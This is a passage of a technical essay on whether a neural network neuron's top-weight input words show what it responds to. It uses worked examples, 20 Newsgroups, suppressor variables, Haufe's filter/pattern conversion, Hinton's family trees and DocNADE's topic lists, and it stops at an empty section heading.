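# Reading what a neuron responds to from its highest-weight input words

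## How a neuron's top words are read

The simplest neural network that takes words as input has one input for each word in a fixed vocabulary. Each unit in its middle layer has a weight for every word, a number that sets how much the word raises or lowers the unit's output. To learn what a unit does, researchers often list the ten words with the largest weights and name the unit based on them. A unit with *scripture*, *christ* and *god* near the top of its list is named "religion", and one with *modem* and *floppy* is named "computing".

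Listing a neuron's highest-weight input words requires only the trained weights, not documents or runs of the network. But people who make these lists usually want to know which texts raise the neuron's output. That depends on everything the neuron adds up, including the many inputs left off the list, which are most of them. When does a list of top words tell us what a neuron responds to?

### The network

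A *bag of words* represents a document by one number for each word in the vocabulary. It ignores word order, so "the rangers beat the braves" and "the braves beat the rangers" become the same input. Papers differ in which numbers they use. *Modeling documents with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Glover, 2016) uses 1 if the word occurs in the document and 0 if it does not. *Replicated Softmax* (Salakhutdinov and Hinton) replaces each word's count n with log(1 + n), rounded to the nearest whole number. With natural logarithms, one to three occurrences become 1, four to eleven become 2, and thirty become 3.

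Between the input and the output sits a layer of *hidden neurons*. Each one computes

h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_V x_V + b)

Here V is the number of words in the vocabulary and xᵢ is the input for word i. The *input weight* wᵢ is the number by which this neuron multiplies that input. The *bias* b is a constant that the neuron adds whatever the document contains. If b is negative, the weighted inputs must add up to more than its absolute value for the total to be positive. The result h is the neuron's *activation*.

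The letter f stands for the *activation function*, which turns the sum into the output. ReLU passes a positive sum through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. Chen and Zaki (2017), in *KATE*, write the same computation for a whole layer at once as z = g(Wx + b), where the matrix W holds every neuron's weights. A single neuron then corresponds to one row of a weight matrix, which is how Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, introduce the idea to their students. (Some papers lay the matrix out the other way, with one neuron per column. Nothing hangs on it.)

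When a neuron's inputs are words, absent words contribute zero, so the neuron adds the weights of the words that are present, plus the bias. *Document Neural Autoregressive Distribution Estimation* (Lauly, Zheng and colleagues, 2016) uses this form of the sum for DocNADE, a network that learns to predict a document's words from other words in the same document. A word that occurs twice adds its weight twice, unless the researcher has compressed the counts.

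These weights start out arbitrary, and training adjusts them until the network does its task well. That task is often reconstruction. An *autoencoder* is a network trained to reproduce its input at its output, and its narrow hidden layer forces it to compress the document. Glover's network contains an autoencoder with 50 hidden neurons and a vocabulary of 2,000 words, which makes 100,000 input weights. Its training does not reward neurons for representing topics, so a reader of the weights has to establish case by case whether a neuron represents one.

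### One neuron by hand

This example uses an invented neuron with a ReLU activation, a bias of −1.0 and a vocabulary of five words. Each input is 1 if its word is present and 0 if it is absent.

| | Input weight | Document with *christ*, *god*, *people* | Document with *modem*, *people* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *scripture* | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| *christ* | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| *god* | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| *people* | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
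| *modem* | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Bias | | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Sum | | 1.6 | −1.9 |
| Activation | | 1.6 | 0 |

The neuron's activation is 1.6 on the document about Christ and 0 on the one about modems. Most people would call it a religion neuron from its weights, and these two documents support that reading. But *scripture*, the word with the largest weight, occurs in neither document, so the activation of 1.6 came entirely from words with smaller weights.

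The neuron's output also depends on its activation function. ReLU gives zero for the modem document. With tanh, the same two sums give about 0.92 for the religious document and −0.96 for the modem document. The modem document's output is then slightly larger in magnitude, and later layers can use it.

### From weights to a label

The recipe has five steps:

1. Take the input weights of one hidden neuron.
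2. Sort them.
3. Keep the ten words at the top.
4. Ask what the ten words have in common.
5. Write that down as the neuron's *label*.

The ten words are the neuron's *top-word list*. Ten is only a convention. With a vocabulary of 2,000 words, the list covers 0.5% of the neuron's weights. It usually omits the sizes of the weights, so a reader cannot tell whether the tenth word's weight is close to the first's or a small fraction of it. It also omits the bias.

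A computer can do the sorting, but the fourth step requires judgement and carries the main assumption. Lauly and colleagues acknowledge that understanding what hidden units represent is "not a trivial affair". They present the method as a "simple approach" that treats a neuron's connection to a word as the importance of that word for the associated topic. Glover similarly concludes from the relative importance of words to a neuron that one can interpret the neurons as topics. But every neuron has ten largest weights, whatever it has learned. The sorting step would return ten words even for a network with random weights, and a determined reader might well find a theme in them.

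"Largest" can also mean two things. Ranking by *positive weight* lists first the words that push the neuron's sum up the most and puts the most negative weights last. Larochelle and Lauly rank this way in *A Neural Autoregressive Topic Model*, as do Lauly and colleagues in their later paper on DocNADE. Glover ranks by *absolute weight*, which ignores the sign, so the list holds the words that move the sum the most in either direction.

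For the invented neuron, ranking by positive weight gives *scripture*, *christ*, *god*, *people*, *modem*. Ranking by absolute weight gives *scripture*, *christ*, *modem*, *god*, *people*. The top three words are all religious in the first ranking but include *modem* in the second. A reader who sees only the words can't tell that *modem* is there because it lowers the sum, which makes the neuron less likely to respond. They might conclude that the neuron responds to religion and computing, or that it has no clear topic.

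Ranking words by absolute weight makes some sense when the activation function is tanh, because a strongly negative output is then as much a response as a strongly positive one. Even then, it would be better to print a separate list for each sign. Absolute ranking makes less sense for ReLU and its variants. Glover's network uses a "leaky" ReLU, which divides a negative sum by fifty instead of setting it to zero as an ordinary ReLU does, so the invented neuron's −1.9 would become −0.038. In such a network, a word with a large negative weight mostly suppresses the neuron's output. If the ten weights largest in absolute value are all positive, ranking by absolute or signed weight gives the same list, but a reader cannot tell this from the words alone.

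### The same habit in topic models

People were reading ten-word lists before they read them off neurons, and much of the practice comes from topic modelling. *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) introduced LDA, a model that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over the vocabulary. Fitting LDA to a collection of documents yields the topics and their proportions in each document, without anyone naming the topics in advance.

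People name the topics after the model is fitted, by looking at each topic's most probable words. In the paper that founded the field, Blei and colleagues fitted a model with 100 topics to 16,000 Associated Press articles, printed the top words of four topics, and named them "Arts", "Budgets", "Children" and "Education". Three of the names are easy to accept. The education list begins with *school*, *students*, *schools*, *education* and *teachers*, but further down it has *Manigat*, *Namphy* and *Haiti*, which the label doesn't account for. Leslie Manigat and Henri Namphy were both rulers of Haiti in the late 1980s. In a footnote, Blei and colleagues explain that they use the word "topic" for intuition and make "no epistemological claims" about the hidden variables beyond their usefulness in representing distributions over words.

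The habit of reading an LDA topic by its top words carries over to neurons easily, perhaps too easily, because the two kinds of list look identical. An LDA topic consists of word probabilities, which are never negative and add up to one, and its top words are the ones it produces most often. A neuron's input weights can take any value, including negative ones. They determine how the neuron responds to words in its input, so a word can have a very large weight even if it rarely appears.

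This method also depends on having words at the input, as in a bag-of-words network, where the list can be read directly from a neuron's weights. A *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that researchers now use to break up the internal states of language models, takes in vectors of numbers computed by another network, so its neurons have no weight for *christ* or *modem*. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) explicitly connects these autoencoders to topic modelling, but its method has to learn an additional matrix, after training, to give each neuron a distribution over words that people can inspect.

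### The 20 Newsgroups corpus

A researcher who labels a neuron "religion" can use the group names in 20 Newsgroups as evidence that religion is one of the subjects in the documents. The dataset is a collection of messages from Usenet, a network of public discussion groups, and each message comes with the name of the group in which it appeared. Five of the groups deal with computers, among them *comp.graphics* and *comp.sys.mac.hardware*. Two deal with sport (*rec.sport.baseball* and *rec.sport.hockey*) and three with religion or atheism (*alt.atheism*, *soc.religion.christian* and *talk.religion.misc*). The others range from motorcycles and medicine to cryptography, guns and the Middle East.

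The version in the UCI KDD Archive's *20 Newsgroups* (1999) has 20,000 messages, a thousand from each group. Later work mostly uses a slightly smaller set of about 18,800. The loader in the Python library scikit-learn, documented in *fetch_20newsgroups*, supplies 18,846. Salakhutdinov and Hinton give 18,845, and Glover and Lauly's group both give 18,786. These differences are too small to matter for reading word lists.

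How researchers prepare the text before training matters more. Salakhutdinov and Hinton removed common function words, reduced the remaining words to their stems, and kept only the 2,000 most frequent in the training set. They trained on 11,314 postings and tested on 7,531 later ones. Lauly's group and Glover also limited the vocabulary to 2,000 words. After this preparation, the average posting contains about 52 words, counting repeats, so at least 97 percent of its 2,000 inputs are zero. A word outside the vocabulary cannot appear on any neuron's list, even if it fits the topic well.

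The group names make the corpus a convenient test because training of this kind does not use them. Salakhutdinov and Hinton used them only to check whether a search for similar documents returned postings from the same group. If a neuron's top words match the subject of a group, the network has learned from word patterns alone a division that Usenet's users had made. Larochelle and Lauly point to such matches when they present their lists. Zhong, Keith and Field (2026) still use the corpus in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*. They merge the twenty groups into ten broader labels and use "computer" and "religion" as known subjects in their experiments, although they interpret neurons from the texts that activate them and not from input weights.

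Still, the groups are only a rough check on a neuron's label, because they overlap. The UCI archive notes that about 4 percent of the messages were posted to more than one group, and neighbouring groups share much of their vocabulary. scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features* trains a linear classifier that learns one weight per word for each of four groups, and the words *god* and *people* count in favour of both *alt.atheism* and *talk.religion.misc*. A neuron with *god* high on its list could therefore match either group or both. "Religion" would be a fair label for it, but would not distinguish believers' messages from atheists'.

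The raw messages also include headers, signatures and quotations from earlier posts. In the same exercise, which ranks words by weight multiplied by average frequency, the top five words for *alt.atheism* are *keith*, *god*, *atheists*, *people* and *caltech*. The word *caltech* ranks highly because some people who posted to the group, including a frequent contributor named Keith, used California Institute of Technology e-mail addresses. After a filter removes most of the headers, signatures and quotations, the top five words are *don* (from *don't*), *people*, *say*, *religion* and *post*. Few readers would guess from this second list that the group was about atheism.

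## What a large weight does and does not imply

We can infer only how much a word changes the neuron's sum from a large weight alone. If the weight of *scripture* is 2.0, adding the word to a document and changing nothing else raises the sum by 2.0. The increase is the same whatever other words the document contains, because the sum has no term that combines two words. None of the activation functions described above decreases as the sum rises, so adding a word with a positive weight can't lower the neuron's output.

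Labeling a neuron "religion" implies that documents about religion raise its output and that most other documents don't. Large weights on religious words don't establish this, because each weight gives the effect of one word when the others stay the same, and a religious document differs from one about modems in dozens of words. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* illustrates the difference with a linear model that predicts wages from a 1985 survey of workers. Older workers in the survey tend to earn more, yet the model's coefficient for age is negative. The coefficient gives the effect of an extra year of age at a fixed level of experience, whereas among real workers age and experience rise together.

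To get from a neuron's weights to a label, a reader has to assume that:

1. the words with large weights occur often enough to account for much of the neuron's variation;
2. the words left off the list don't outweigh the words on it;
3. the inputs are on a scale that makes their weights comparable;
4. a change in the sum shows up as a response, given the neuron's bias and activation function;
5. a word's weight reflects its own connection with the topic and doesn't correct for some other word.

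Each of these can fail while the list of top words looks perfectly convincing.

### Frequency

A word can affect a neuron only in the documents that contain it. If a word occurs in a fraction p of the documents, and its input is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent, the input has variance p(1 − p). Multiplying the input by a weight w multiplies its variance by w², giving w²p(1 − p). If words occurred independently, the variance of the neuron's sum would be the total of these terms, and each word would have a definite share of it.

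The table applies this to the invented neuron from the previous section, with invented document frequencies.

| Word | Weight w | Documents with the word | w²p(1 − p) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *scripture* | 2.0 | 1% | 0.0396 | 14% |
| *christ* | 1.5 | 2% | 0.0441 | 16% |
| *modem* | −1.2 | 5% | 0.0684 | 25% |
| *god* | 0.8 | 20% | 0.1024 | 37% |
| *people* | 0.3 | 50% | 0.0225 | 8% |

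The word *god* ranks fourth by absolute weight but first by share of variance, while *scripture* drops from first to fourth. The effect is large because word frequencies differ so much. A word found in 1% of documents must have a weight about five times as large as that of a word found in half of them to contribute the same variance.

scikit-learn's guide recommends a closely related adjustment, which is to multiply each coefficient by the standard deviation of its input. For inputs of 0 and 1 this gives the square root of the fourth column (ignoring the sign), so the order is the same. In the wage model, union membership has the largest raw coefficient. After the adjustment, age, experience and education have the most influence.

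Multiplying each weight by the word's *average* input, as scikit-learn does in its newsgroup exercise, gives yet another order. For the invented neuron, the products are 0.16 for *god*, 0.15 for *people* and 0.02 for *scripture*, so *people* moves up to second place though it accounts for the least variance. This ranking favours common words, even those that do little to distinguish one document from another. At the extreme, a word that occurs in every document adds the same amount each time and acts as part of the bias.

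The raw weights correctly show which word would change the sum most if it appeared, while the variance shares show which words account for most of the differences in the sum between documents. Renaming the neuron "god" because of the table would also be misleading, since a document containing *god* and none of the other four words has a sum of −0.2, so the ReLU neuron outputs zero.

The weights of rare words are also less reliable. During training, each document adjusts a word's weight in proportion to the word's input, so a document without the word does not change it. In a training set of 11,314 postings, a word that appears in 1% of them has its weight adjusted by only about 113. The weight therefore depends more on the peculiarities of a few texts, and perhaps on its arbitrary initial value.

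### The tail

For a neuron with a 2,000-word vocabulary, a list of the ten highest-weight words leaves out 1,990 weights. These can be individually tiny and still matter together. If a newsgroup posting contains 41 different words with a weight of 0.05 each, they add 2.05 to the sum, slightly more than *scripture* adds with its weight of 2.0.

The tail's effect depends on the signs of its weights. If the ninety weights had random signs, most of them would cancel, and their total would typically be about 0.5 in either direction (0.05 times the square root of 90). If they are all positive, they add up, and the neuron partly measures document length, because longer documents contain more words of every kind.

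Suppose the invented neuron had another 1,995 words, each with a weight of 0.05 and each found in 2% of documents. An average document would contain about 40 of them, which would together add 2.0 to its sum. Much of this is the same from one document to the next, and a lower bias could offset it. The variation between documents would still add about 0.098 to the variance of the sum, nearly as much as *god* contributes and about a quarter of the new total.

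If a document contains m unlisted words, and none has a weight larger than t in absolute value, their weights must sum to between −mt and +mt. With 40 such words and a t of 0.05, that is between −2 and 2. The religious document from the previous section had a sum of 1.6 from its listed words and the bias. With 40 unlisted words, its total could be anywhere from −0.4 to 3.6, so the list doesn't settle whether the neuron is active. Authors who rank by absolute weight could let readers make this calculation by also printing the eleventh weight and the bias, but they rarely do.

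A label based on the top ten words can still be right when the many smaller positive weights add up to a large total. Those weights might belong to *church*, *faith*, *prayer* and a hundred similar words, in which case "religion" is right and the top ten are a sample of the evidence. Checking this requires adding up each word's contribution in real documents.

### The scale of the inputs

A weight is an amount per unit of input, so its size depends on the unit. Measuring age in months instead of years makes its coefficient one twelfth as large without changing the predictions. Researchers encode words in several ways, so the size of a word's weight likewise depends on the encoding.

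One common encoding is *tf-idf*, which multiplies a word's count by a factor that is larger for rarer words. scikit-learn uses it in the newsgroup exercise, after compressing the counts. In its simplest form, the factor is the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the fraction of documents that contain the word. It is 4.61 for a word in 1% of documents and 0.69 for a word in half of them. The table shows the weights the invented neuron would need with tf-idf inputs to produce the same sums as before, for documents in which no word occurs twice.

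| Word | Weight with 0/1 inputs | tf-idf input when present | Equivalent weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *scripture* | 2.0 | 4.61 | 0.434 |
| *christ* | 1.5 | 3.91 | 0.383 |
| *modem* | −1.2 | 3.00 | −0.401 |
| *god* | 0.8 | 1.61 | 0.497 |
| *people* | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.433 |

The neuron's response to every such document is unchanged, but *god* now has the largest weight and *people* has almost the same weight as *scripture*. The table shows that a ranking of raw weights depends partly on the encoding, though a network trained from the start on tf-idf inputs might well learn different weights from those in the table.

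The rounded log-counts described earlier make less difference, because most words have the same input as in a 0/1 encoding. The inputs can differ when a word is repeated. For example, four mentions of *god* give an input of 2 and add 1.6 to the sum, slightly more than a single *christ* adds.

Multiplying all of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and its bias by ten makes its output ten times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten cancels the change exactly. *Path-SGD* (2015) describes this property of ReLU networks, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) includes leaky ReLU among the functions that have it. The rescaling doesn't change the ranking of words within the neuron, but it makes comparing weight sizes between neurons meaningless, because a neuron whose top weight is 20 may do the same job as one whose top weight is 2. It doesn't work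 with sigmoid or tanh, since larger weights push those functions towards their limits and change the shape of the response.

### Sign, bias and activation function

A negative weight lowers the neuron's sum, and the activation function determines how that affects the output. The next table shows the effect of adding *modem*, which has a weight of −1.2, to two documents. The sum falls from 1.6 to 0.4 for the religious document, and from −0.7 to −1.9 for a document that contains only *people*.

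| Activation function | Religious document, before and after | *People* document, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.6 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 |
| Leaky ReLU (negative sums divided by 50) | 1.6 → 0.4 | −0.014 → −0.038 |
| Sigmoid | 0.83 → 0.60 | 0.33 → 0.13 |
| tanh | 0.92 → 0.38 | −0.60 → −0.96 |

With ReLU, *modem* can only reduce a response that other words have produced, and in the second document there was no response to reduce. Leaky ReLU behaves almost the same. With sigmoid, the output moves towards 0, which one can reasonably read as "off". With tanh, the output for the second document ends up close to −1, so *modem* has strengthened the neuron's output in the negative direction.

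Which direction of a tanh neuron counts as positive is arbitrary. Reversing the sign of all its incoming weights, its bias and its outgoing weights swaps the words at the two ends of the ranking but leaves the network's output the same, a symmetry that Zhao and colleagues also list. A list of the largest positive weights therefore shows only one end of a tanh neuron, and which end it shows depends on chance in training. Lauly and colleagues, who ranked words this way, had less success interpreting tanh neurons than sigmoid ones. The missing negative ends might be part of the reason, although a tanh neuron could also be hard to label even when both ends are shown.

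Ranking by absolute weight mixes words with positive and negative weights, as it did for the invented neuron. The second word in the list that Glover headed "Religion" is *windows*. If its weight has the opposite sign to those of *christians* and *christ*, the neuron may separate religious postings from computing ones. If the sign is the same, both subjects move the neuron in the same direction, and "Religion" describes only half of what it does. The religious words could also all have negative weights, so that religious postings suppress the neuron. The printed list is compatible with all of these readings, and including the sign of each weight would have ruled out most of them.

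Published lists of top words leave out the bias, which can greatly change what a neuron responds to. With the document frequencies given earlier and words occurring independently, the invented ReLU neuron is active in about 12% of documents. About three quarters of those contain *god* and *people* but neither *scripture* nor *christ*. The weights of *god* and *people* add up to 1.1, so with a bias of −1.0 the activation is only 0.1. If the bias were −1.2, the neuron would be active in only about 3% of documents, all of them containing *scripture* or *christ*. The list of top words would be the same, but the label "religion" would fit the neuron much better.

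### Correlated words

The calculations so far have treated words as independent. Real words come in company, and this can either strengthen a label or undermine it.

For inputs of 0 and 1, there is an exact formula for the difference between the neuron's average sum in documents with word i and its average sum in documents without it:

difference = wᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼ × [P(j | i) − P(j | not i)]

The sum runs over all the other words j. P(j | i) is the share of documents with word i that also contain word j, and P(j | not i) is the same share among documents without word i. If words are independent, every bracket is zero and the difference equals the weight. In that case, one can read a weight directly as the neuron's average reaction to documents containing a word.

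Correlation with other words increases the difference when their weights have the same sign. Suppose half the documents with *scripture* also contain *christ*, and 80% of them contain *god*. With the frequencies used above, and no other correlations, the difference for *scripture* rises from 2.0 to about 3.2, so the neuron responds more strongly to documents with *scripture* than you would expect from the weight alone. Similarly, the neuron could respond strongly to documents with *church* even if *church* had a weight of zero, because *god* and *christ* tend to occur in them.

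If *hong* and *kong* always occur together in a corpus, only the sum of their weights affects the neuron's activation on any document in it. Weights of 1.5 and 0, 0.75 and 0.75, or 3.0 and −1.5 produce the same activations but different lists of highest-weight words. Weaker correlation causes a milder version of this problem. When scikit-learn refitted the wage model on different parts of the data, the coefficients for age and experience varied widely, and one tended to be positive when the other was negative. Dropping age made the coefficient for experience much steadier.

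#### A word that cancels noise

The most troublesome case is a word that is unrelated to the topic but needs a large weight. In a newsgroup archive, for example, some users might sign all their postings, whatever the topic, with Einstein's remark that God does not play dice. If a posting about religion contains *god* once in its text, the signature adds one more *god* and one *dice*. A neuron that takes word counts as inputs, with a weight of 1 for *god* and −1 for *dice*, would get a total contribution of zero from the signature and 1 from the text.

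| Posting | Count of *god* | Count of *dice* | Neuron's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither religious nor signed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Religious | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Signed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Religious and signed | 2 | 1 | 1 |

To detect religion perfectly, the neuron gives *dice* as large an absolute weight as *god*, even though *dice* is equally common in religious postings and all others. Statisticians call such an input a *suppressor*. It carries no information about the topic on its own, but it helps remove irrelevant variation from another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the medical example of a disease that depends on blood pressure and not on age. A model may still need age as an input, because normal blood pressure changes with age.

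The irrelevant word can even have the larger weight. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) derives the general formula for two inputs. In this example, the formula gives *dice* a weight of −2 if the signature contains *god* twice and *dice* once. Ranking words by absolute weight would then put *dice* first for a neuron that detects religion.

Ranking by positive weight would keep *dice* off the list, but it isn't a safe remedy. The best-known analysis of the problem comes from brain imaging, where researchers had been reading the weights of trained classifiers as maps of brain activity. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give an example with two measurement channels. The first has a correlation of 0.83 with the signal and the second only 0.04. The best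 linear classifier reaches 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first, with the same sign, because the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The equivalent misleading word would be one that tends to be missing when *god* appears for reasons unrelated to religion.

#### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish a *filter*, the weights that extract a signal from the inputs, from a *pattern*, which describes how strongly the signal shows up in each input. A list of a neuron's highest-weight words is part of a filter, but people tend to read it as if it were a pattern.

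Their remedy converts one into the other:

A = Σₓ W Σₛ⁻¹

W has one column of weights per neuron, and the columns of A are the patterns. Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and Σₛ is the covariance matrix of the neurons' weighted sums. For a single neuron, the formula reduces to the covariance between each word's input and the neuron's sum, divided by the variance of that sum.

In the signature example, suppose 20% of postings are religious and 10% are signed, independently of each other. The count of *god* then has a variance of 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. The count of *dice* has a variance of 0.09, and the covariance of the two counts is also 0.09. Weighting these values by 1 for *god* and −1 for *dice* gives each word's covariance with the neuron's sum, which is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 for *god* and 0.09 − 0.09 = 0 for *dice*. Dividing by the sum's variance, 0.16, gives a pattern of 1 for *god*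 and 0 for *dice*, as expected.

Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets, each with 64 channels and a known true pattern. The weights of three logistic classifiers had correlations of 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76 with the true pattern, while the converted patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. The classifier with the 0.65 correlation had been trained to keep most of its weights at or near zero. Sparse weights like these give a shorter list of channels or words, but in this test the shorter list was still unreliable.

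Similar gaps appear inside language models, where the inputs are internal values instead of words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines 150 linear classifiers trained on the internal states of two models. It compares directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The pattern had a cosine of 0.99 with the difference between the averages of the two classes, but the weights had a cosine with the pattern of only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. The weights also varied more than the pattern did when the classifiers were trained on different parts of the data.

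Whether the pattern is the right thing to look at depends on the question. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) defines an important input as one that has a statistical association with the target, so assigning any importance to a suppressor is an error by that standard. The paper also shows that two popular tests, deleting an input and shuffling its values, assign importance to suppressors. But those tests do detect a real effect, because without *dice* the neuron in the example would misclassify every signed posting as religious. The weight of −1 is correct and useful for explaining how the neuron computes its output. It misleads only as a description of which documents the neuron responds to, which is what a topic label is supposed to be.

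The conversion requires documents, so it loses the main convenience of reading weights. It is also linear, so it describes the sum before ReLU or tanh is applied. For nonlinear cases, Haufe and colleagues suggest fitting a regression from the output back to the inputs, which generally has no simple formula. If two topics tend to occur together, the pattern for one will include words from the other.

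Word frequencies cause a further problem. Haufe and colleagues state that weights can be interpreted directly if the inputs are uncorrelated. For words, this guarantees only that the weights and covariances have the same signs and zeros. The invented neuron's words were independent, yet their covariances with its sum are 0.128 for *god*, 0.075 for *people* and 0.020 for *scripture*, because a common word has a larger variance. Dividing each covariance by p(1 − p) removes this effect and gives the difference in the average sum between documents with and without the word, as in the formula above. This difference is probably the better basis for a word list, although for rare words the average comes from few documents.

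### What algebra cannot settle

A neuron with the same weights can need different labels in different collections of text. For example, the neuron with weights of 1 for *god* and −1 for *dice* could be applied to a board game forum where 30% of postings contain *dice* once, 1% contain *god* once, and nobody uses the Einstein signature. If the two words occur independently there, *dice* accounts for about 95% of the variance in the neuron's sum. With a tanh activation, the neuron then mainly separates postings that mention dice from postings that don't.

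We also can't use algebra to determine how often suppressors reach the top of real word lists. Most of the theory concerns classifiers, which have a known target to recover, but a hidden neuron in an autoencoder has no such target. Training gives *dice* a negative weight only if doing so helps the network reconstruct documents, which depends on the corpus and on what the other neurons have learned. If the network has spread a topic over several neurons, even a correct account of one neuron's weights won't yield a single topic.

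## Word lists read from trained networks

Algebra can show how a list of top words might mislead, but we have to look at trained networks to learn whether real neurons have readable weights. Researchers have published readings of trained neurons' weights since the 1980s. Most cover only a few of a network's neurons and rarely explain how those neurons were chosen.

### Hinton's family trees

In one of the earliest examples, the inputs are people instead of words from documents. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. The network receives a person and a relationship, such as Colin and *aunt*, and has to produce the person or people who fit. The twelve relationships yield 104 such facts,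 and Hinton trained the network on 100 of them.

Each of the 24 people has a separate input, which is 1 for that person and 0 for everyone else. These inputs feed six hidden neurons. The inputs don't indicate who is Italian or who is old, so a neuron can learn to separate people by nationality or age only from the facts about their relatives.

Hinton printed all 24 weights for each of the six neurons and interpreted three of the neurons. Neuron 1 mainly distinguishes English from Italian people. Neuron 2 encodes a person's generation, with an intermediate output for the middle generation. Neuron 6 encodes the branch of the family.

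These readings avoid most of the difficulties with bag-of-words inputs because only one person's input is on at a time. The neuron's sum is that person's weight plus any bias. No other inputs add to the sum, and there is no second active input that could be correlated with the first. Ranking the people by weight therefore also ranks them by how strongly the neuron responds to them.

A list of the top ten names would still have left out part of the pattern. The two trees contain eight grandparents, twelve people in the middle generation and four grandchildren. If the weights of neuron 2 sort people cleanly by generation, its ten largest weights belong either to the eight grandparents and two people from the middle generation, or to the four grandchildren and six people from the middle generation. A reader of either list could easily miss the neuron's three levels, which are visible when all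 24 weights are shown.

None of the six neurons encodes a person's sex, which Hinton calls "initially surprising". He thinks this is probably because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so the sex of the first person adds nothing. Six other neurons receive the relationship, and one of them only predicts the sex of the answer. Hinton thought that including a relationship such as *spouse* would have put more pressure on the network to encode the first person's sex.

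For a neuron labelled "old", Hinton suggested specifying the set of people for whom it is active, which avoids the question of whether the network understands age. On this view, the neuron divides the people into two groups, and the label is our description of that division. The label is easy to check with 24 people, but much harder with thousands of newsgroup postings.

To make the weights easier to interpret, Hinton shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update. A weight then stays large only if training keeps pushing it away from zero, so its final size indicates how useful it is for reducing the network's error. Without the shrinking, the network reached a negligible error after 573 passes through the training examples. The published weights come from training with the shrinking for 1,500 passes.

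The shrinking also sometimes leads two neurons to develop very similar weights, each half the size a single neuron would need. This happens because two weights of w/2 have a smaller sum of squares (w²/2) than one weight of w. Anyone who judged a feature's importance from only one of these neurons would underestimate it.

Hinton trained the network twice from different random starting weights and tested it each time on the four held-out facts. It got all four right once and three the other time. Simple correlations between inputs and outputs would have counted against the right answers, so the network had learned something about the structure of the families. But this tests the whole network, and the result would be the same whatever Hinton had called neuron 6. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) also printed the weights of the six neurons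 and named the same three.

### DocNADE's four topics

Displaying every weight, as Hinton did, is impractical when the inputs are documents. Lauly and colleagues trained DocNADE on 20 Newsgroups with 50 hidden neurons, each with 2,000 weights. For four neurons with sigmoid activations, they printed the ten words with the largest positive weights, and interpreted the four lists as religion, space, sports and security.

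| Label | Ten words, from the largest weight down |
|---|---|
| Religion | *jesus, atheism, christianity, christ, athos, atheists, bible, christians, sin, atheist* |
| Space | *shuttle, orbit, lunar, spacecraft, nasa, space, launch, saturn, billion, satellite* |
| Sports | *season, players, nhl, league, braves, playoffs, rangers, hockey, pitching, team* |
| Security | *encryption, escrow, pgp, crypto, nsa, rutgers, clipper, secure, encrypted, keys* |

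These lists are about as clear as any published. In each list, at least nine of the ten words fit the label, and no word appears in two lists. The security words belonged together in 1993, though they look miscellaneous today. PGP was an encryption program, and Clipper was a US government encryption chip whose keys were to be held in escrow for the authorities.

The labels don't always match a single newsgroup. The sports list includes *nhl* and *hockey*, the baseball words *braves* and *pitching*, and *rangers*, a team name in both sports, so "sports" is a better label than the name of either sports group. The religion list includes both *christians* and *atheists*, so the neuron probably responds to arguments about religion from both sides.

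Ten words can also provide fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence. The religion list contains *atheism*, *atheists* and *atheist*, along with *christianity*, *christ* and *christians*. Lauly and colleagues describe their text as stemmed, but a stemmer would normally merge at least *atheist* and *atheists*. If the list had one entry for each root, these ten words would fill only six entries, leaving room for four more words from further down the ranking.

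Larochelle and Lauly had already printed the same four lists in 2012, so the two papers provide only one set of evidence. Their supplement to the 2012 paper adds pseudocode and maps of the word vectors, but no lists for the other 46 neurons.

#### *Rutgers* and *athos*

Three words in the table don't obviously fit. *Billion* probably comes from arguments about the cost of space programmes. *Rutgers* is a university in New Jersey with no special connection to encryption that would explain its place on the security list. It does have a connection to religion, since Humanist's *Electric Mystic*, a guide to religious discussion groups on Usenet, lists the moderator of *soc.religion.christian* at a machine called *aramis* at rutgers.edu. In the copy of the corpus on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, one posting quotes a message whose identifier begins with *May.13* and ends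 with *geneva.rutgers.edu*. Quotations like this put *rutgers* into postings on whatever subject the original message covered.

*Athos* is probably the name of another Rutgers machine. Athos and Aramis are two of Dumas's three musketeers, and system administrators often named machines in sets. A reader who didn't know this might take *athos* for a religious word, because Mount Athos in Greece is a centre of Orthodox monasticism. They would then count it as a tenth match for the label, although it is part of an address.

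The place of *rutgers* on the security list is harder to explain. Some people at Rutgers may have posted often about encryption. Alternatively, the neuron may respond to both encryption and messages that passed through the Christian group's moderator, in which case "security" describes only part of what it does. The list can't show which explanation is right, but reading the postings that contain *rutgers* and activate the neuron probably would.

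#### Less readable networks that worked better

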